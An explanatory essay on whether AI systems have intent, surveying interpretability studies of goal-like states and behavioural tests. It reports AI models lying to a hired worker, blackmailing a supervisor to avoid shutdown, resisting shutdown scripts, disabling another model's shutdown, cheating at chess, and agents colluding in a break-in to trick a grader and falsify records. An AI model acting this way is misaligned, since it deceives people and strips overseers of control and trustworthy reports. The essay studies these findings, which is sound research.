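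The mouse's choice of route is partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. A formula using three distances, including how far the cheese was from the corner, was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for how many steps away it was.

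About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues noticed that 11 of these channels had high values at the location of the cheese. To test whether the network used these values, they ran it on one maze but replaced the values in the 11 channels with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

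This comparison directly applies the second test. Two mazes with different walls but the cheese in the same place give two realisers of the same state, and swapping them should make no difference if only the cheese's location matters. It usually made none, but the 11 per cent shows that the channels also have some other influence.

Mini and colleagues then changed a single activation out of 32,768, setting one number in channel 55 to 5.5. This often sent the mouse past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze, but it worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top-right corner. In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, the mouse followed the direct path to the chosen square with an average probability of 0.647 per step. If that probability held at every step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move about 1.3 per cent of the time. Editing all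 11 channels raised the figure to 0.695 per step, or about 2.6 per cent for ten steps. Putting real cheese on the square worked even better, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

They also calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made moves towards the cheese much less likely across 100 mazes, but adding it did not make them more likely. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. If these vectors measured how strongly the network was drawn to each place, both adding and subtracting them should have worked.

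The network passes the experiment that a wall-following program would fail, because changing a state inside the network sends the mouse somewhere else in the same maze. But that state is more like a belief than an intention. If someone convinces the shopper that the shop has moved, she will walk to a different street while still intending to buy milk. Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Whatever makes the network go *towards* cheese may lie in the weights that use the cheese's location, rather than in any activation they edited.

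### Probing a language model for its goal

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for a goal inside a language model acting as an agent. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, a text map of a grid and had it move one step at a time towards a goal square. They then trained *probes*, small separate programs that try to recover information from a network's activations.

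The better of two probes correctly identified about 70 per cent of the squares as wall, open space, goal and so on. On average, it placed the goal less than two steps from its true position. Another probe, used to test for a plan, predicted the model's first move 66 per cent of the time from activations recorded just before the model gave that move. It was right only 42 per cent of the time with activations recorded before the model began its written reasoning, but these earlier activations worked better for longer sequences. With them, the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The model therefore seems to have some trace of a route before it writes anything.

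The recovered maps may also explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe recovered, which is what we would expect if the agent were heading for where it took the goal to be. Some of this agreement must be chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real grid (about 87 per cent) slightly better than the recovered map (82.5 per cent).

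A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Arghal and colleagues also tried replacing the activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either where it read the grid or just before it gave its move. Replacing every layer where the model reads the grid is close to giving it a different grid, so this doesn't identify an internal state that carries the goal. Arghal and colleagues say the causal link has not yet been established.

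*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives another reason for caution about probes. Its probe estimated how firmly a model had settled on its next action, and the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A baseline that used only a length as input reached 0.64. Much of the information a probe seems to find inside a model may therefore be available from a much simpler source.

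### Changing words that a model has not said

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had more success with interventions. They studied Claude models made by Anthropic, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they looked for the direction in its activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, starts from an average:

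$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations in layer $\ell$ at position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ for those in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ alters $h_{\text{final},t'}$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 texts so that it would pick out words the model is generally disposed to say rather than quirks of one passage. The model's final step then converts the result into a score for each word.

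In one prompt, the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left the rest alone, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the answer matching the swapped-in concept in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

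The same swap can also change several answers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent in reply to questions about France. This is what we would expect if a single state fed many responses, but not if it were only a label for one. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, however, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

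One example in the study comes closer to an intention than those about spiders and countries. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote a second line ending in "coming fight", and "fight" was already active before the model began that line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the planned ending influenced the steps towards it. An intention should also influence the steps towards its goal, but this is a single example and the plan lasted for only one line.

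Some behaviour does not depend on the internal states that researchers can read. In tests on eight passages, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the name of the passage's language in those states. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also bypass the states they can read, so finding no sign of a bad goal is weaker evidence than finding one.

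### Personas and emergent misalignment

A model's character lasts longer than its plan for a rhyme. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which represent traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) sets out the recipe. Researchers tell a model to show a trait, then tell it to avoid the trait, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first:

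$$v_\ell = \overline{a_\ell}(Y^+) - \overline{a_\ell}(Y^-)$$

Adding a multiple of $v_\ell$ to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Chen and colleagues also showed that the vectors can be used to detect when further training has changed a model's character.

Later work has made these vectors look less like simple controls. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) consistently found that adding and subtracting a vector did not have equal and opposite effects, so altruism and its opposite may not be two ends of one scale. It also found that models' rhetoric could differ from their strategies, which is a problem for the view that a persona vector represents what a model is trying to achieve. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that some traits interfere with each other when combined, and concludes that a map is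 a better metaphor for them than a slider. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that strong steering can make a model less coherent, and describes the vectors as a summary, rather than a complete account, of the underlying mechanism.

Persona vectors change a model's activations directly, and training on a narrow task can also change its character broadly. As *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) recounts, Betley and colleagues further trained a language model on insecure code, and it began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. Others produced the same effect with training data on medicine, finance and extreme sports. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

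*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) linked emergent misalignment to particular features inside a model. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The feature that did most to push the original model towards misbehaviour also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that try to change the model's idea of the character it is playing. The paper calls this the "toxic persona" feature.

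In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested such features in four models with published weights. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. Steering single features also brought misaligned models back almost to normal. Unlike the cheese vector, these features worked in both directions, and they satisfy the first test well. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

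Playing a villain is different from having a goal, though. Harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm as well as for deception and manipulation. Deception might serve some further aim, but it is hard to see what aim sarcasm would serve. The more natural explanation is that these ways of speaking appear together in stories about villains.

The evidence on the second and third tests is weaker. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour was broad but uneven across questions. A model's activations on a question before the harmful training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards, so the result seems to depend partly on tendencies the model already had. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that this was largely due to differences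 in response length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could repeatedly push models into and out of misalignment. They found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. Soligo and colleagues, however, found similar directions in models that had undergone separate harmful training, and could use a direction from one model to suppress misbehaviour in another. Researchers have not settled whether the same parts of the network are responsible each time.

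### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective to test whether teams of auditors could discover it, with or without access to the model's internals. Developers often train language models with the help of *reward models*, programs that score their answers. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Marks's team trained a model to believe that reward models have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The team also trained it to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so.

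Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to this model. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" were consistently among the 25 highest-scoring words, even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. In a comparison model without the objective, neither word was in the top 25 on any prompt. An older method for reading activations, the *logit lens*, found neither word in the model that had the objective.

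The finding could help auditors, but it doesn't show that these states made the model put chocolate in recipes. The words might be active only because so much of the model's training concerned reward models and their biases. Results from a second model give this possibility some support. Its developers trained it on documents describing ways to cheat at coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning, during which it learned to cheat. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "trick" already scored highly after training on the documents alone, and reinforcement learning raised their scores further.

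In a third experiment, Gurnee and colleagues did test whether a disposition causes behaviour, this time a good one. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of 10,000 tasks and trained it to answer questions about which principles it ought to consider, but never to behave differently in the tasks themselves. They then gave it 27 records in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, and asked it for progress reports. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average dishonesty of its reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody had asked it to reflect. Removing the directions for 176 words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but made no difference to the original model.

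In this case training put a state into the network, the behaviour improved, and removing the state undid most of the improvement. The state acted as a cause even though it consisted of many directions. The result was less clear in a second test, which used 100 role-plays in which the model had secret instructions to deceive the user. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 directions raised it to 0.23. But removing them from the original model also raised its score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the effect did not come from undoing the training.

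### One goal or many tendencies?

These results could mean that the edits change goal-like states that drive behaviour. They could also mean that a network contains many tendencies that depend on context, and that a single edit happens to shift several of them together. The fact that one edit alters many kinds of behaviour doesn't by itself favour the first explanation. Alcohol makes people louder, clumsier and more willing to lend money, but nobody thinks it does this by giving them a new goal.

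A system with a goal should be flexible about how it reaches that goal. If someone edits its target, it should find routes to the new target, including ones it has never taken, and try another if the first is blocked. The maze network does this to some extent, because the same kind of edit draws the mouse through mazes with different walls. The second reading better explains the mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner, which depends on how near the cheese is.

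Tendencies, by contrast, should show up where the situation partly resembles the training data, whether or not they serve the current goal. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some of their grids, and the language model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Of the model's wrong moves in those grids, 75 per cent were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Tendencies also explain emergent misalignment better than goals do, because it is uneven and seems to depend heavily on what the model was like before fine-tuning.

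The readings overlap, since the shopper's intention also depends on context. She might forget the milk if she met an old friend on the way. The important difference is how wide a range of situations one state governs, and for how long. The best evidence in language models concerns a single answer, a line of verse or a short report. None of these studies found a state that keeps a model working towards one outcome through hours of varied tasks, and that redirects all of the work when somebody changes that state.

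The model with the hidden objective would be a good place to look for such a state. Researchers could remove the directions for "reward" and "bias" and see what happens to all its odd habits. If it stopped adding chocolate to recipes and recommending bottled water, but could still write recipes and give advice as well as before, that would be evidence that a common objective causes the habits. If it dropped only one habit, they would be separate tendencies learned in training.

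## Reading intent from what AI systems do

Most people who want to know why an AI system did something have a record of what it did, and often its *chain of thought*, the working that many language models write out before they answer or act. They can't edit the system's activations and run it again. The same record usually fits several explanations, though people may read intent into it because they judge one another by what they say and do.

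### The chatbot and the captcha

In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told American television viewers about a test of GPT-4. The model had to solve a captcha, a puzzle of distorted letters that websites use to keep programs out. It couldn't, so it sent a request for help to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote back that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Harari concluded that the model could already manipulate people.

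Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares this story with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with a captcha-solving service. They had given it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and they dealt with the worker on its behalf. When it lost track halfway through, they reminded it that the worker could solve captchas. OpenAI's published account did not mention the prompts or the help.

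The lie was apparently the model's own idea, though hiring a worker was not. According to OpenAI, when the researchers had the model reason aloud, it wrote "I should not reveal that I am a robot" and that it should make up an excuse. At least four explanations fit this behaviour.

The model may have been pursuing the goal of getting the worker's help, and lied because the truth might have put him off. It may have been following an ambiguous instruction, since people who give an assistant a false human name could well be asking it to pass for human. It may have been playing a character, the explanation Quanta Magazine prefers, comparing chatbots to improvising actors. Many people with poor eyesight complain online about captchas, so poor eyesight is a likely excuse for a character called Mary Brown who can't solve one. Or the lie may have been a by-product of how people rewarded the model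 in training. If they preferred smooth, obliging answers, the model may have learned to produce such answers whether or not they helped with the task.

More than one of these can be true, since a character can have goals, but they make different predictions. If the worker had said he liked working for robots, a system steering towards getting his help would have had no reason to lie, but an improviser playing Mary Brown might still have mentioned her eyesight. A single conversation can't show which would have happened.

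### Blackmail in an invented office

Later studies ran the same scenario many times. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues had models handle email for an invented company. As Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the system down at five o'clock and that he was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

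The study covered 16 models. In the main version, the company had also abandoned the goal that the model had been instructed to promote. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta (from Elon Musk's company xAI) in 80 per cent, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over the goal, no model blackmailed anybody. Some models still did when only the threat remained. Instructions forbidding such behaviour reduced Claude Opus 4's rate, but only to 37 per cent.

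The models therefore did not blackmail people at random. But the comparison doesn't show whether they were pursuing a goal or imitating a character, because the threat that gave them a reason for blackmail also made blackmail a likely next event in the story. In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This is some evidence against the idea that the model was only acting, since an actor should be more willing to commit a crime he knows is fictional. However, a model that recognises a test may just give the answer the testers seem to want.

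### Refusing to shut down

An AI system could resist being switched off as a means to another goal, without having the will to survive that its resistance seems to show. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, described a chatbot that had copied itself to another server after learning it would be replaced. He said that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine connects the story with a test in which Apollo Research instructed the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a document from Anthropic. He added that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

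Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, tested shutdown more directly. They gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message warning that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time. He is not surprised, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

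The researchers then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When they specified that the instruction applied even if shutdown interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. This fell to 2 per cent only when they said that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter wording, presumably in another version of the test. Schlatter's team suggested survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as possible reasons for the resistance, but doubted that these fully explained it.

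Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined the ambiguity in a similar set-up. They counted a model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 per cent of runs without a warning, and in 84 per cent when the prompt said a shutdown message might appear and that it must comply. They read its reasoning in the remaining runs and found it trying to finish the maths or save its work, and often wondering whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

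They then told the model that shutdown took precedence over the maths, and that it should comply by asking for the next problem. It complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied every time when they said they would wipe it from the machine and a newer model would replace it. The same instructions worked on o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini in 500 runs. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

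If these models had a strong drive to survive, it should have shown when they faced being wiped. But the results don't prove that the earlier resistance was a misunderstanding, because a clear order can also work by outweighing a reason to resist. "If they shut me down I can't finish, so I should stop them" is sound reasoning for any system with a task, and a model could follow it until a higher-priority instruction overrode it. The follow-up is good evidence against a survival aim that persists across tasks, but much weaker evidence against a goal that the models take from the prompt and pursue for one session.

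Later findings also conflict. Fortune (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once prompts stopped stressing how important the goal was, and the team noted that businesses almost never write such prompts. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz didn't use such language either, and they found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two had a history of friendly dealings. Pressure to complete a task can't explain that result, but imitation of a character could, because loyalty to a friend is a common theme in the stories that language models learn from.

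### The lesson of the apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of research with earlier attempts to teach apes language. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee called Washoe and teaching her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Projects with other apes followed, and by 1978 many researchers thought they were close to a breakthrough.

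The psychologist Herbert Terrace had similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. But he recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers, and found that they were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange. The other researchers had collected striking examples without checking how often an ape would produce them by signing more or less at random until food arrived.

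Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, find the same faults in research on AI *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not want the system to have. They say this research relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has unclear theory and uses exaggerated language. In one study, models played chess against a strong program. The researchers had good grounds for saying that o3 cheated, because it tried to rewrite the board position in 74 per cent of games. But they also counted unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, though these might simply have been bad moves.

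They make a similar complaint about the blackmail study. According to the study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The study therefore shows that models *can* choose blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often they would in ordinary use.

They also argue that a model's behaviour often seems menacing because of the story built around the test. Suppose researchers instruct a model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered, yet a model wavering between "finish the task" and "shut down" is also facing conflicting instructions. The comparison would make a good control experiment, but it does not yet explain the behaviour. If a model disobeyed in 5 per cent of dessert runs and 90 per cent of shutdown runs, conflicting instructions alone could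 not account for the difference.

Summerfield and colleagues base their objection to words such as "pretend" and "willing" on an account of chatbots as role players, which Murray Shanahan and colleagues set out in 2023. On this view, a language model can take on many characters and has no single identity behind them. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly. We can't infer from the gangster breaking legs on stage what the actor wants or how he will behave at home.

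Comparing a model to an actor explains why its behaviour in one invented scenario is poor evidence of how it would behave in others. The comparison is a weaker reason to deny that the model has goals, because an actor has aims of their own offstage, and on Shanahan's account the model may have nothing equivalent. If the same character appeared in almost every scene and pursued the same outcome each time, calling it a role would not help anyone predict what the model would do next.

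The paper also responds to several objections. One is that a single case is enough to show what a model can do. The paper replies that if a tennis player wrongly calls a ball out, we need to see whether it happens again before deciding that she cheats. Another is that AI models improve from year to year and apes don't, which the paper accepts. A third is that the stakes are high enough to justify acting on weak evidence. The paper replies that the importance of an outcome shouldn't affect how researchers assess the evidence for it. That is right about belief, but it doesn't rule out taking precautions, since people insure their houses without believing that they will burn down.

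### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a real company, began in an OpenAI test of how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had discovered a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part, though many may never have come across the other agents' messages.

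OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder. Wijk and Cotra, of the evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, instead inferred that the agents' main motive was to find out how the marking program worked so they could trick it into passing them.

They based this on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that learning about the marking program was the most common reason agents gave for joining in. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials the group could use. The agents recognised the attack was outside their assignment, but thought it would help their "peers".

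Written reasoning doesn't always show what produced an answer. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models often changed their answers because of a hint but mentioned it in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. In this incident, though, what the agents did supports what they wrote. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers that counted as success, and OpenAI's marking program would have accepted them. But the agents had read a description of the test and wrongly believed that the program would also check how they got the answers, so they spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate. A goal of passing, combined with that false belief, explains those days of work in a way that a desire for the answers doesn't.

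The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but openly discussed cheating in their reasoning, which fits less well with a careful plan to deceive. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this openness may be a habit from training, because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on what they write in their reasoning. So even if the agents had a goal, the way OpenAI rewarded them may partly explain how they pursued it.

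The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes, and couldn't question the main model involved. Their remit didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators therefore had much better evidence about what the agents were trying to do that week than about why they were disposed to do it.

James Lewis argues in an article for CEPA that machines have instructions, not intent, which would make even "motive" the wrong word. He points out that nobody says a Tesla "went rogue" when its program fails to recognise a stop sign. He holds that a program is still carrying out human instructions even when it works out a course of action and writes the code for it. He worries that talk of intent shifts liability from the programmer to the machine.

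He is right that describing the agents' motives doesn't excuse OpenAI, which chose the tasks and was responsible for keeping the agents contained. But the comparison to a car missing a stop sign is poor, because a car doesn't look for another way to miss the sign after an engineer corrects its program. The agents tried one method of fooling the marking program after another, and nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions explain why they wanted to pass the test, but we also need to know what they expected to find at Hugging Face to explain why they attacked that company.

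### Mistakes that serve a purpose

Zack M. Davis's *Algorithmic Intent* (2020) gives a general argument for inferring intent from behaviour of this kind. Someone who adds 143 and 28 and gets 161 has forgotten to carry the one. The wrong answer doesn't benefit him, and he will correct it once someone points it out. Davis contrasts this with a father who wants to talk calmly to his teenage son but "loses control" and makes threats. The father may sincerely regret it, but he tends to lose control when calm talk isn't getting him what he wants, so the threats are unlikely to be random mistakes.

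Davis concludes that we should treat intent as a cause of optimised behaviour, which systematically brings about outcomes that rank high on a recognisable scale of preference. Such behaviour doesn't occur repeatedly for no reason. He also expects the behaviour to survive disturbance. If somebody shuffles the books while a woman is sorting her shelf, she will sort them again, but an ordinary sorting program won't detect that a part it has already dealt with is out of order. Davis calls the inferred cause "algorithmic intent" to make clear that it need not be conscious.

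A commenter on the essay, Viliam, objected that this seems to cover anything that has been optimised. Pale skin helps people in dark climates make vitamin D, but nobody has pale skin because they intend to make the vitamin. Another commenter, Said Achmiz, replied that Dennett's intentional stance excludes such cases, because assuming a goal doesn't make skin colour easier to describe.

That answers the example, but locating the cause of deceptive behaviour is a harder problem. Davis counts a firefly as deceptive when it imitates another species' mating signal to lure prey. Evolution selected that signal for its results, and the firefly may just be following a fixed routine. Training can likewise select behaviour that gets results without leaving the model any goal that guides it now. Davis gives a good reason for rejecting coincidence as an explanation, but the cause he infers could lie in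 the training, the prompt or the model itself.

### Four ways to separate the explanations

*Why Did My Model Do That?*, a study of how to diagnose misbehaviour in language models, found that changing the prompt or the environment was by far its most effective way to test a suspected motive. The UK AI Security Institute now varies features of the environment systematically. It notes that a model might delete important files because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding, rather than because it is working against anybody.

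One check is to *reword the instruction*. If the behaviour disappears once the priorities are clear, ambiguity may have caused it, as in the Gemini experiment. But a clear order can also override a goal, so it helps to try changes that leave the order alone. Researchers could ask the model beforehand what it would have to do if a shutdown message appeared. If it answers correctly and then resists anyway, it did not misunderstand the instruction. They could also tell the same story in dull language, without the affair or the villain. Behaviour that comes from imitating a character should depend on such details more than behaviour that comes from a goal.

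Another test is to *remove the incentive*. The models stopped blackmailing when they had nothing to gain from it, and there was no resistance to shutdown once the maths was finished. For the agents at Hugging Face, this would mean telling them truthfully that the marking program checks only the answer. If they were trying to pass, they should submit the answer and stop. If they kept investigating the program, a habit from training would be the better explanation.

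Researchers can also *block the usual route* and see whether the system finds another, as the shopper would if her street were closed. We can learn little about this from the blackmail study, because its scenario left the model hardly any other route. A better version would begin with several harmless ways to delay the shutdown, such as appealing to another manager, and close them one at a time. If the model went straight to blackmail while the harmless ways were still open, it would look more like it was repeating a familiar story than choosing the means to an end.

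The remaining check is to *change the goal* and keep everything else the same. For example, the model's task could change from solving maths problems to testing whether the shutdown script works. Letting the script run would complete that task, so a model that resisted shutdown only to finish its work should now allow it. If it still resists, the cause may be a habit, a character or an aim of its own.

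Any of these checks can be confounded, because a new prompt may change more than the researcher intended, as the mention of C-4 did in GPT-4's translation test. *Why Did My Model Do That?* raises this problem and recommends combining methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way, which could include looking inside the network. Its investigation of DeepSeek R1 also shows that researchers can consider too few explanations. In one test, the model deceived people because it was staying consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written into the record as though it were the model's own.

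## Whether danger from AI depends on its having intent

Someone who wants to repair a misbehaving model needs to know its motive. Whether the model is dangerous to people is a separate question, and the simple argument set out at the start is too quick an answer to it. Its premises are that intent does not really cause behaviour and that an AI system could threaten people only through an intent of its own.

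Suppose a man plans to poison a family's water. He buys the poison on Monday, finds the cistern padlocked on Tuesday, and returns on Wednesday with bolt cutters. A follower of Skinner tells the family that "he intends to poison you" only renames what the man is doing. A defender of the bundling argument says that his intention is really many brain processes, and a follower of Churchland says that there are no intentions. Even if one of them is right, the family should not drink the water, because the man may still have poisoned it.

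If a doubt about intent applies equally to people and machines, it can't show that machines are safe, because it would also show that poisoners are safe. We can call this the *symmetry reply*. It doesn't show that any machine is dangerous. Danger depends on what a system will do, and we can't settle that by deciding whether intent is a real cause of behaviour.

A sceptic can say instead that people have real intentions and machines don't. The argument then depends entirely on the claim that a threat requires intent, which is false if "threat" means a danger. Thin ice is a threat to skaters, and the man who kept pumping poisoned water was a danger to the household although he meant it no harm. The claim is true by definition only of threats that someone utters, since nobody utters a threat by accident.

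The view that the danger from AI depends on intent still has some merit. Plots are usually harder to guard against than accidents, because a plotter who is stopped tries another way, as when a thief who finds a padlock returns with bolt cutters. The better sceptics argue that AI systems lack whatever makes a person persist like this, though they disagree about what that is.

### Experience

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the technology writer Venkatesh Rao compares fears specific to AI with the fear of ghosts. He borrows Ryle's idea of philosophical nonsense, sentences that read well but have no definite meaning, and thinks most popular talk of machine "intentionality" or "general intelligence" is of this kind. People notice that a program can look more moves ahead than a person, extend the trend, and imagine something with superhuman intentions. Rao points out that by this reasoning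 a printed bus timetable may be smarter than its readers, since it shows the next 1,000 moves.

Rao thinks that talk of superhuman intentions could make sense only if the system had experiences, or, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there were something it is like to be the system. He allows that a salamander might keep its experiences if someone replaced its neurons one by one with silicon. But he denies that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, has experiences. It was trained on a heap of text from the internet, and Rao doubts that a system could learn from this to tell itself apart from the world around it.

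The timetable is a good objection to measuring intelligence by counting moves. But a timetable doesn't change when the bus breaks down, whereas the maze agent changes its route when a corridor is blocked. We can predict this, and judge how well a system steers, without knowing whether the system has experiences. Rao accepts that a thermostat has a simple kind of intention. Many systems could fall between thermostats and the godlike machines he mocks, steering with more knowledge and for longer than a thermostat does.

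Rao grants in his essay that training in a body might give a machine experiences of a world. A reader asked him about robots trained this way that could plan and invent as people do. Did he think that nobody would build them, that they would not want to crush humanity, or that they would be unable to? In the essay, Rao says only that we are about as likely to face a distinct problem of aligning such machines as to discover that ghosts are real.

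Rao accepts that AI poses ordinary engineering risks, and his examples of ordinary risks include nuclear weapons that could end the world. We can therefore infer little about the size of the danger from his classing AI's risks as ordinary.

### Evolved drives and programmed targets

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will give AI systems drives for survival, dominance and resources. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that AI development looks more like dog breeding, because people decide which systems to copy and choose helpful and obedient ones.

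Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that the word "goal" covers two things. An evolved creature has lasting drives that hold in every context and are tied to a sense of self and an impulse to stay alive, while a program has a narrow target that depends on context and involves no self. Boudry applies the same distinction to deception. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know what it is doing, but the deception helps its genes to spread. A language model in use gains nothing comparable, so he says its lies only look like deception.

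That is a coherent way to use the word, but it concerns where a trait came from more than what it does now. If a chatbot talks a pensioner into sending her savings to the wrong account, she loses the same amount whether or not the chatbot had a stake in it. Boudry largely agrees. He denies that AI systems have lasting ambitions, but in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, an essay for Human Progress, he says that role-play which works like deception is reason enough not to give today's agents free access to people's email and bank accounts.

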